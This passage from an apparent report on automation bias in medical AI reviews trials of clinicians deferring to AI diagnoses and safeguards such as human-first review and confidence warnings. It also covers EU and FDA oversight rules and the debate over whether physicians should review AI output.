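The result for the ranked list is more worrying, because doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so that a doctor stops thinking of others. However, the list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step argument was wrong in only four, and the extra cases may have been ones where the wrong diagnosis was especially tempting. Some radiologists might also have reached the wrong diagnosis without the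 advice.

Explanations take time to read. The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the short answers 63, so a doctor who reads 240 words a minute would need about half a minute more per case, and longer to also check the argument against the scan. Glancing at the reasons to see if they seem relevant is a poor substitute for checking them, since the physicians using CORA often gave up right answers when a citation only seemed to support the AI.

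### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer can also reduce deference. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. Recording a first judgment also lets people compare it with the AI's answer, and gives the hospital the data it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

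Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first version of the task. In the human-first version, people judged each photograph, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the AI-first version, they saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Both groups therefore answered twice and had seen the same information by the end.

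The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Lay people's accuracy differed by half a point between the two orders (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians' accuracy was two points higher with AI-first (−5.0 to 9.1). The interval for physicians is wide enough that AI-first could make them usefully more accurate or moderately less accurate.

The evidence that AI-first increased deference is suggestive at best. The share of deferential lay people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher with AI-first, but the increases were not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of explanation and order, with only about 19 in each. The increase therefore amounts to about four people and could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless call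 their results "clear evidence" for human-first, and Columbia DBMI says the clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer when the AI went first.

Everett and colleagues tested the effect of this order using a language model and more detailed cases. In the human-first group, 43 physicians worked out a diagnosis with their usual resources before consulting the model. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the model from the start. In both groups, the model could also list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis.

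The AI-first physicians scored 85% and the human-first physicians 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). These results are a reason not to assume that human-first is always safer.

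However, they don't show how the order affects resistance to wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the model alone scored close to 90%. With an adviser that accurate, people who defer more will usually score higher. After the human-first group saw the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Making a judgment first may also make people less likely to accept correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The German dermatologists who hardly changed their ratings towards the AI's fit this pattern, although their study had no comparison group that saw the AI's ratings first.

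Human-first review takes moderately more time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, human-first physicians averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for AI-first physicians. The difference became significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised it to 92 seconds, or about 15%. In a clinic, the added time depends on what the AI is for. Reading the scan first adds little work for a radiologist who would have read it anyway, but a hospital that bought the AI to avoid that reading loses most of the saving.

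In Xu and colleagues' experiment, lay people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but this did not improve their final accuracy. They were judging photographs of strangers, though, and nobody has shown that answering first would make a worried patient more careful. A health chatbot that asked patients for their own guess would also have to withhold it from the model until the model had answered. Otherwise the guess could sway the model, as physicians' diagnoses sometimes did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

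### Warnings about particular answers

A warning on a doubtful answer can direct attention to the cases that need it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of 100 cases, and a warning appears on four of the errors and 19 of the 95 right answers. A doctor who examines only the 23 marked cases can catch as many as four errors with about a quarter of the work of examining all 100. But rejecting every marked answer without examining it would discard 19 right answers to avoid four wrong ones.

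Qazi and colleagues tested such warnings in a trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Both groups received the flawed advice, unlike in the team's earlier trial, but only one group received warnings.

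The warnings had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the rating was the average from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

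Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with flawed recommendations, scores on those vignettes were about 15 points higher. In the earlier trial, flawed advice appeared to lower scores on the affected vignettes by about 28 points, so the warnings may have prevented roughly half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

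The published result is a single average over correct and wrong recommendations, so the warnings' effect on responses to correct ones is unknown. This matters a great deal because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, and the average effect could reverse if fewer were. Suppose the warnings raised scores by 20 points on vignettes with wrong recommendations and lowered them by 4.8 points on the others, which would produce the trial's average gain of 7.6 points. If only 5% of the recommendations had been wrong, the same warnings would have lowered the average score by about 3.6 points.

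The trial may also overstate how well the ratings would detect an AI's natural mistakes. Researchers inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it would not necessarily have given. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, and the other two models might share them, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could be worse than no light, because it gives the doctor another reason not to check the advice.

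A physician can read a coloured light almost instantly, but investigating a red one may take several minutes. The published summary does not report how long physicians spent on each case, nor does it separate the effect of the reminder about ChatGPT's general accuracy from that of the individual ratings. A further trial could give some physicians only the reminder, and use mistakes the model had made by itself.

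These warnings have not been tested with patients. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu argues that a health AI should sometimes tell people clearly not to rely on its answer. A patient who cannot evaluate the medical reasoning could still respond by seeing a doctor. But the warning would have to appear only with risky answers, because a standard notice under every answer would not help a patient tell which ones are risky.

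### Training

General training in AI has not been enough to prevent automation bias, as the first trial by Qazi and colleagues showed in physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. In the second trial, physicians in both groups had at least 10 hours of training with language models, but those who also saw warnings did better, so the training had left room for improvement.

Training might work better if it teaches people about a specific kind of error. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this with students in a flight simulator. Students whose training covered automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors.

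A plausible reason for the difference is that an instruction from a computer reminds trained people to check, but nothing on the screen reminds them when the computer misses a problem. If medical training works the same way, it may help a doctor question a wrong diagnosis from a language model but do little for a radiologist whose AI has failed to mark a tumour.

Medical schools are starting to teach students about automation bias before they work with patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used an application with a built-in chatbot. Using the chatbot lets students see how an AI's answer affects their own reasoning, which a lecture alone cannot do. But a single exercise can't show whether they will still check an AI years later, after it has given them thousands of right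 answers.

Training takes hours once and adds no fixed step to each case, so for a doctor who sees many patients it takes less time than most other safeguards. These studies don't make clear whether it leads doctors to reject more correct advice. Doctors who learn mainly about an AI's failures may become too suspicious of it, so a course should also show them how often the AI corrects mistakes like their own.

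In experiments, lay people have received only brief training. The participants in Xu and colleagues' study had learned the usual signs of melanoma, but wrong advice with a written explanation lowered their scores by 21 points. The explanations cited the same signs, such as an uneven border, so knowing them may even have made the explanations more persuasive.

### Accountability and second reviewers

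People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it. The flight-simulator students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. These correlations may not be causal, since careful people may both feel more responsible and check more.

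Experiments that made people accountable had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make the pilots feel accountable, it made no significant difference. But in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so a further instruction may have added little. Doctors are in a similar position, so the pilots' result is the better guide to what another reminder of responsibility would achieve in a hospital.

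Requiring doctors to justify only their overrides encourages deference, whereas holding them accountable for accuracy gives them a reason to accept correct advice as well as catch errors. Effective accountability would probably reduce the number of cases they complete, as rewards for checking did in the earlier non-medical experiment.

For patients, accountability has little to add, since they already suffer the consequences of a bad decision. They need a better way to check.

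In *Automation bias and errors*, pairs of students in the simulator missed unannounced events and followed wrong directives as often as students working alone. If two people each catch 40% of an AI's errors and check independently, together they would catch 64%. But each student in a pair may have expected the other to check, and both were looking at the same automated messages.

A second reviewer in a hospital may therefore add little if both reviewers begin with the AI's answer. It would be better for one of them to read the case without the AI, and to get a third opinion when the two disagree. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it would keep one judgment independent. It requires two clinicians' time for every case, so it makes most sense where an error is very dangerous or where two people already read each scan. A patient could ask a relative for a second view, but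 a relative who reads the same chatbot conversation has the same incomplete information.

### Planted errors

An accurate AI rarely makes mistakes, and people get worse at spotting things as they become rarer. A hospital could plant extra errors so that clinicians see them more often, using software that reveals each one as soon as the clinician responds, before it can affect a patient. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine.

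Suppose a radiologist reviews 50 AI readings a day and the AI is wrong in 1% of them. The radiologist would see a real error about once every two days. If the hospital planted one error a day, the radiologist would see three times as many errors while reviewing only one extra case for every 50. After 100 working days, the hospital could estimate the radiologist's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

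Two laboratory results suggest that training could help. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had met some of the computer's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not completely. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again.

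People are less willing to report a target when it is rare. Planting errors in the AI's output makes errors less rare, so it may lead clinicians to report more of the AI's real mistakes but also to dispute more of its right answers. A hospital would need to measure both effects and the time spent on needless disputes.

The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. In the lung trial, the AI tended to fail on slides that the pathologists also misread. If a hospital takes an easy slide and changes the AI's right answer to a wrong one, most pathologists will catch the error, and the hospital will overestimate how well they catch real ones. It would be fairer to plant errors that the AI has made before and that later tests exposed.

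A company probably could not do this safely with patients. A chatbot that deliberately gave sick people false advice, even briefly, could harm someone who closed the conversation before the correction. Practice cases with invented patients would avoid that risk, but people with an urgent question are unlikely to work through them first.

### Monitoring how often clinicians accept advice

The share of an AI's recommendations that a clinician accepts is, by itself, a poor measure of over-reliance. A clinician who uses an AI that is right 99% of the time should accept about 99% of its answers. Software can easily record acceptance rates, and a hospital might ask anyone who accepts nearly all recommendations to check more. In the lung trial, pathologists gave the AI's diagnosis in 93% of readings and were nearly always wrong when they gave a different one, so pressure to disagree more often would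 probably have harmed patients.

A moderate acceptance rate can be just as misleading. The nurses and physicians whom Choudhury and colleagues studied accepted 84% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, giving an overall rate of 66% that might be mistaken for healthy scepticism. The researchers suggest that people may accept a wrong recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check, and an acceptance rate does not show which reason applied.

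To find over-reliance, a hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could check later biopsies or final diagnoses for a random sample of cases, including ones where the clinician agreed with the AI. If it investigates only disagreements, it will miss the errors that both made. In a second random sample, the software could hide the AI's answer until the clinician had recorded a judgment, which would show how often clinicians change right judgments, as well as wrong ones, after seeing the AI's answer.

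Hiding the answer in 2% of cases would take far less time than hiding it in all of them. The follow-up would still take staff time, and an individual clinician might see too few errors in a year to give a reliable rate. Clinicians who know the hospital is watching their acceptance rate might also reject a few harmless recommendations to lower it. No trial found so far tests whether such monitoring changes how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

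Monitoring patients would be harder still. A chatbot company can see what its model advised, but it usually can't see whether the patient followed the advice or what the illness turned out to be. It could ask users a few weeks later, as Breda and colleagues did to collect diagnoses from Fitbit users, but patients who had become seriously ill might be the least likely to reply.

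## Whether a clinician should have to check the AI

The safeguards described so far try to make human review work better. In 2026, articles in two leading medical journals questioned whether medicine should rely so heavily on it. One argues that clinicians cannot handle the burden of review, and the other that they are likely to make a good AI's decisions worse. Medical associations reply that a physician must stay in charge. The law requires less than a check of every answer.

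### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

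The article does not require doctors to check each result, but it does require checks for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Awareness of the risk is also a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled both the airline pilots, who knew not to trust an alert alone, and the physicians in Pakistan, who had studied how AI fails.

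Article 14 does not bind medical AI yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates and also lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it, but the regulation now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

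Article 14 could still stop applying directly to medical devices. *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, reports that the 2026 amendments left devices under both the AI Act and the device regulations. But *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal under which the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly.

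In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. Federal law exempts such software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

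The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for its reading of the last criterion. Under that reading, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency therefore does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and a few test results, but would regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

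The guidance is not binding, and software can meet the criterion by making a review possible, even if clinicians review its output poorly. The physicians who used CORA could read the passages behind its answers, but they often gave up a right answer when a passage only seemed to support a wrong one.

This exemption covers only tools for professionals, so software that makes recommendations to patients does not qualify. But American law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot may not count as one even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

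The FDA may eventually assess some AI systems more like doctors. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports on a discussion paper from August about medical devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, the FDA describes a competency assessment inspired by how physicians train and qualify. The FDA is seeking comments on the paper, which sets no rules. This kind of assessment would matter most for systems whose answers nobody would review individually.

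The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise governments. Under its principles, health professionals must keep meaningful oversight of decisions supported by AI, according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. WHO lists automation bias among the risks to health systems in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), its guidance on models that handle images as well as text, according to The Decoder's *WHO publishes new guidelines for multimodal AI models in medicine*.

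### The argument that review makes care worse

In August 2026 *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. It disputes a forecast by the physician Robert Wachter that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be the "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably worsen the results. They limit the claim to cognitive work, such as taking a history, making a diagnosis or choosing a treatment, and expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of it by 2030.

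The argument depends on AI being better than physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies as evidence that it is. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine specialists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, at lower cost.

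Some of these contests were unfair to the doctors. The physicians in Microsoft's study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The o3 comparison included 75 cases that only the AI was tested on, but this cannot explain the gap. Even if o3 had been right on all 75, it would still have solved about half of the 302 cases that the physicians saw.

The article also cites a trial in real patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under a physician's usual care. This is good evidence for AI autonomy in a narrow task where blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose is right, but diagnoses rarely get such quick feedback.

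Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and for some years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the best programs played better without human help. In chess, however, both players see the whole board. The man with the sore calf never mentioned his flight or the swelling, and diagnostic skill could not have revealed them unless someone asked him or looked at his leg.

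Two of the four authors could profit from the change they recommend. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile account in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a partner in an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that a press release from the journal called the opinion article a "peer-reviewed study". The financial interests are a reason to look closely at how the authors selected and interpreted the results they cite, though they do not make those results wrong.

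The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found physicians performed as well as AI or better, for instance on cases with unusual features. It also notes that language models still behave unpredictably under tests designed to make them fail, and that much thinking in medicine happens during physical procedures, such as surgery and childbirth, that robots cannot yet perform alone.

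### The argument that review shifts responsibility

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) argues against required review on different grounds. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI is right.

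The endocrinologist cannot tell from the screen which choice is better. Suppose that 2% of nodules that look like harmless cysts are cancer, and that the AI flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 such nodules, it flags 18 cancers and 98 harmless cysts, so a flag means cancer in about one case in six. If it flagged only 2% of the harmless cysts, a flag would mean cancer in nearly half of cases. The right response depends heavily on this false-alarm rate, which an endocrinologist cannot learn from a few dozen patients. The developer or a large hospital could measure it.

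This supports Toro-Tobon and colleagues' main complaint, that required review moves responsibility for an AI's safety from its developer to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare. They say that the FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Article 14 and the FDA's guidance on decision support are less demanding. But a hospital may well turn a duty to make review possible into a rule that doctors must review the output, since this is the easiest way to show that a person is in control.

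Their argument does not depend on AI being better than doctors, so it does not support removing the doctor. They point out that hospitals often develop their own emergency department risk scores without regulation, and that primary care chatbots are often unregulated too. If nobody has independently tested such a system, the clinician, however unreliable, may be the patient's only protection. The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen when developers and hospitals leave the checking to individual doctors.

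### The defence of physician review

The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist physicians. The American College of Physicians also wants to limit it to a supportive role. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Whyte said elsewhere that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but objected that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

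That is a good reason for patients to have a doctor, but a weaker one for the doctor to recheck everything an AI does. A doctor can discuss the risks of insulin with a patient, notice that the patient is depressed and take responsibility for the treatment plan without approving every change of dose. Doctors already rely on laboratory machines in this way. Whyte himself doubts that performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine, which suggests that a machine could perform some tests alone.

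A more damaging objection, from the physician Sumant Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* article measure separate steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and often use simulated patients. Decades of research on the quality of care have shown that hospitals can improve such steps without making patients healthier. Before AI alone replaces clinicians, or teams of clinicians and AI, Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, safety and experience.

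The same objection applies to defenders of physician review, because if simulated cases cannot show that AI alone is better for patients, they also cannot show that review makes AI safer. Without better evidence, requiring review is reasonable where an error could kill, but it has a downside if it delays treatment or replaces right answers with wrong ones.

### Physicians with AI compared with AI alone

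Five of the studies described earlier give scores for clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and the AI alone, which allows a rough test of whether a reviewer improves on the AI.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (complex vignettes) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnostic vignettes) | 75% | 82–85% | about 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (dermatology questions) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
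| Guo and colleagues (lung tissue) | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Küper and colleagues (skin images) | 64% | 65% | 79% |

The AI alone performed best in every study. Clinicians did better with it than without it in each one, though the improvement in the first was too small to distinguish from chance. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar result from a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and took longer, but they did not clearly outscore GPT-4 alone.

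Automation bias cannot explain why the clinicians did worse than the AI. A clinician who copied every answer would get the same score as the AI, so pure deference makes review useless but doesn't make the results worse. Results get worse when clinicians reject the AI's correct answers, which is under-reliance. Emanuel and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

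Review does more good than harm when:

AI errors corrected × harm of each > right AI answers overridden × harm of each

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians ended up right on 31 questions that CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 that it got right. Review would have been worthwhile only if CORA's errors did more than twice as much harm as the physicians'. In the lung trial, pathologists were right in 26 readings where the AI was wrong and wrong in 344 where it was right, so the AI's errors would have had to be about 13 times as harmful as theirs. Harm could differ this way if the AI typically missed cancers and doctors typically ordered needless biopsies. But in the lung trial, the AI and the pathologists made wrong diagnoses on the same four kinds of question, so there is no obvious reason to expect such a difference.

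Larger reviews support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. Medical Economics reports that when people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than people alone. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone. At least 20 of the experiments were medical, but most of the pooled evidence may come from people with less training than a doctor and less at stake.

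The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. This result is too weak to support the article's argument, because a team that only matches the AI wastes the physician's time without harming the patient.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, compares clinicians who use a language model with clinicians who don't, which is the choice most hospitals now face. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary of this and a similar review, clinicians with a model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the gain varied with the model, the cases and the study design. The evidence also had a substantial risk of bias, including from journals' tendency to publish favourable results. An average gain over unaided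 clinicians is a reason to provide the tool, but it does not show whether a clinician using the tool does better than the tool alone.

Clinicians may under-rely on AI partly because they are inexperienced with it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in these studies had never used advanced generative AI. As they get used to it, they may follow more of its right answers. The gap between clinicians with AI and AI alone would then shrink, but clinicians who defer more will also catch fewer errors.

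The experiments also test only one way of combining two judgments, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Zöller and colleagues improved on a group of language models by adding the diagnoses of a physician who had not seen the models' answers. A fixed rule combined the lists, so no one could simply overrule a better answer. Emanuel and colleagues therefore have strong evidence against giving a less accurate reviewer an unrestricted veto, but it does not rule out every role for human judgment.

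Vignettes give the AI another advantage, because a person has already collected the relevant facts and written them down. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models did much worse when members of the public had to supply the facts themselves. Chatbots that interview patients have since narrowed this gap, but they still cannot physically examine a patient.

### What trials with real patients add

The Swedish breast-screening trial answers part of Ranji's objection, since its 106,000 participants were real women. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports the full results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with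 73.8% under standard reading, and raised no more false alarms.

Screening can become more sensitive by catching cancers that would otherwise cause symptoms before the next screening, or by finding additional cancers that would not. These are not equally good for patients. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Combined with the percentages above, these rates imply that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 came to light between screenings with AI and 1.8 without it. So screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers were probably of the second kind. Finding them early may save some women's lives and lead others to be treated for tumours that would never have harmed them.

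The trial is strong evidence that AI can safely replace one of two human readers for most mammograms. It cannot settle whether the other reader is still needed, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. Those radiologists may have made the results better than the AI's alone, made them worse or made little difference.

Ranji describes a less encouraging result for AI, from a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care published in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians with a decision-support system built on a language model documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but the system had no effect on the main outcome, treatment failure.

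Ranji takes this as a warning that better steps do not guarantee better health. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the clinicians limited the results, as they did in the vignette studies. The result fits both views, because the trial compared clinicians with and without the system and did not test the system acting alone.

A trial can also miss a real benefit if most patients recover whatever the clinician does. Suppose treatment fails in 5% of visits, one failure in five comes from a wrong decision, and an AI prevents half of those. The failure rate would fall from 5% to 4.5%. A trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. When an outcome is rare but serious, a finding of "no effect" is weak evidence unless the trial is large.

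Researchers could learn more without putting an AI in charge of patients. A hospital could run the system on real cases, hide its recommendations from the clinicians so that no one could defer to them, and later compare them with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. This would show how often the AI was right when the clinicians were wrong, and the reverse. But it would not show what the AI would have learned by asking its own questions, and researchers often could not tell from the outcome whether a treatment the patient never received would have worked.

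### Sorting tasks by accuracy and shared errors

A single rule for all of medicine would require too much review in some places and too little in others. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who raised the objection that bad advice misleads doctors whatever its source, propose a framework that assigns tasks according to two measurements. One is whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate, and the other is how far their errors overlap. These give four zones. The evidence above suggests an arrangement for each:

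| | Errors mostly differ | Errors mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate | A clinician judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and a third opinion settles disagreements | The AI decides, and the hospital checks samples and orders new tests on doubtful cases |
| Clinician more accurate | The clinician decides, then uses the AI as a second reader | The clinician decides, and the AI is useful mainly for saving time |

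The AI outperformed the clinicians on both the dermatology questions and the lung slides, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two tasks. They differ in how often the clinicians were right when the AI was wrong. On the dermatology questions, physicians working alone were right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised the score from 87.5% to 94%. On the lung slides, pathologists working alone were right in only 34 of the 120 readings where their AI was wrong, and perfect choices would have raised the score only from 97.7% to 98.4%. An hour of a specialist's time could therefore do far more good on questions like the dermatology ones, provided the specialist answers before seeing the AI's answer.

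A hospital has to decide for each task, rather than each product, whether a clinician should check the AI. The lung AI that was right on nearly every tumour type also predicted lymph node spread in almost a third of the patients who had none. Within a task, the studies in which physicians did about as well as the AI on unusual cases suggest that those cases should go to a person even when the AI is better on average. The decision also depends on the clinician, since an AI may be more accurate than a trainee but less accurate than a specialist.

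The hardest part is measuring how often clinicians and a model fail together. Amoei and colleagues showed that a hospital would need a very large audit to estimate this, and the answer may change with every new version of the model. Without that audit, a hospital cannot know whether a task belongs in the left or the right column, so where errors are dangerous, it is safer to assume that an independent human reading is needed.

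If the AI made the decisions, people would still need to check its accuracy. Suppose an update doubles an AI's error rate from 2% to 4%. A hospital that established the correct answer for a random sample of about 400 cases would have roughly an 80% chance of noticing the increase. But if it spread those checks over a year in which it treated 20,000 patients, the AI would make about 400 additional errors that year. The hospital would do better to check most of the sample in the first weeks after each update. This kind of checking also gives more responsibility to organisations that can see thousands of cases at once, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues want.

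European law leaves some room for such an arrangement. Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a person can have the power to override or stop a system without reading every output. It is uncertain whether regulators will accept sampling in place of individual review, because the requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

The framework compares AI with a clinician, but patients often do not have that choice. KFF found that some people ask AI about their health because they have no regular health professional or cannot get an appointment. For them, a chatbot that is less accurate than a doctor may still be better than no advice. A rule that a clinician must check the chatbot's answers protects them only if a clinician is available.
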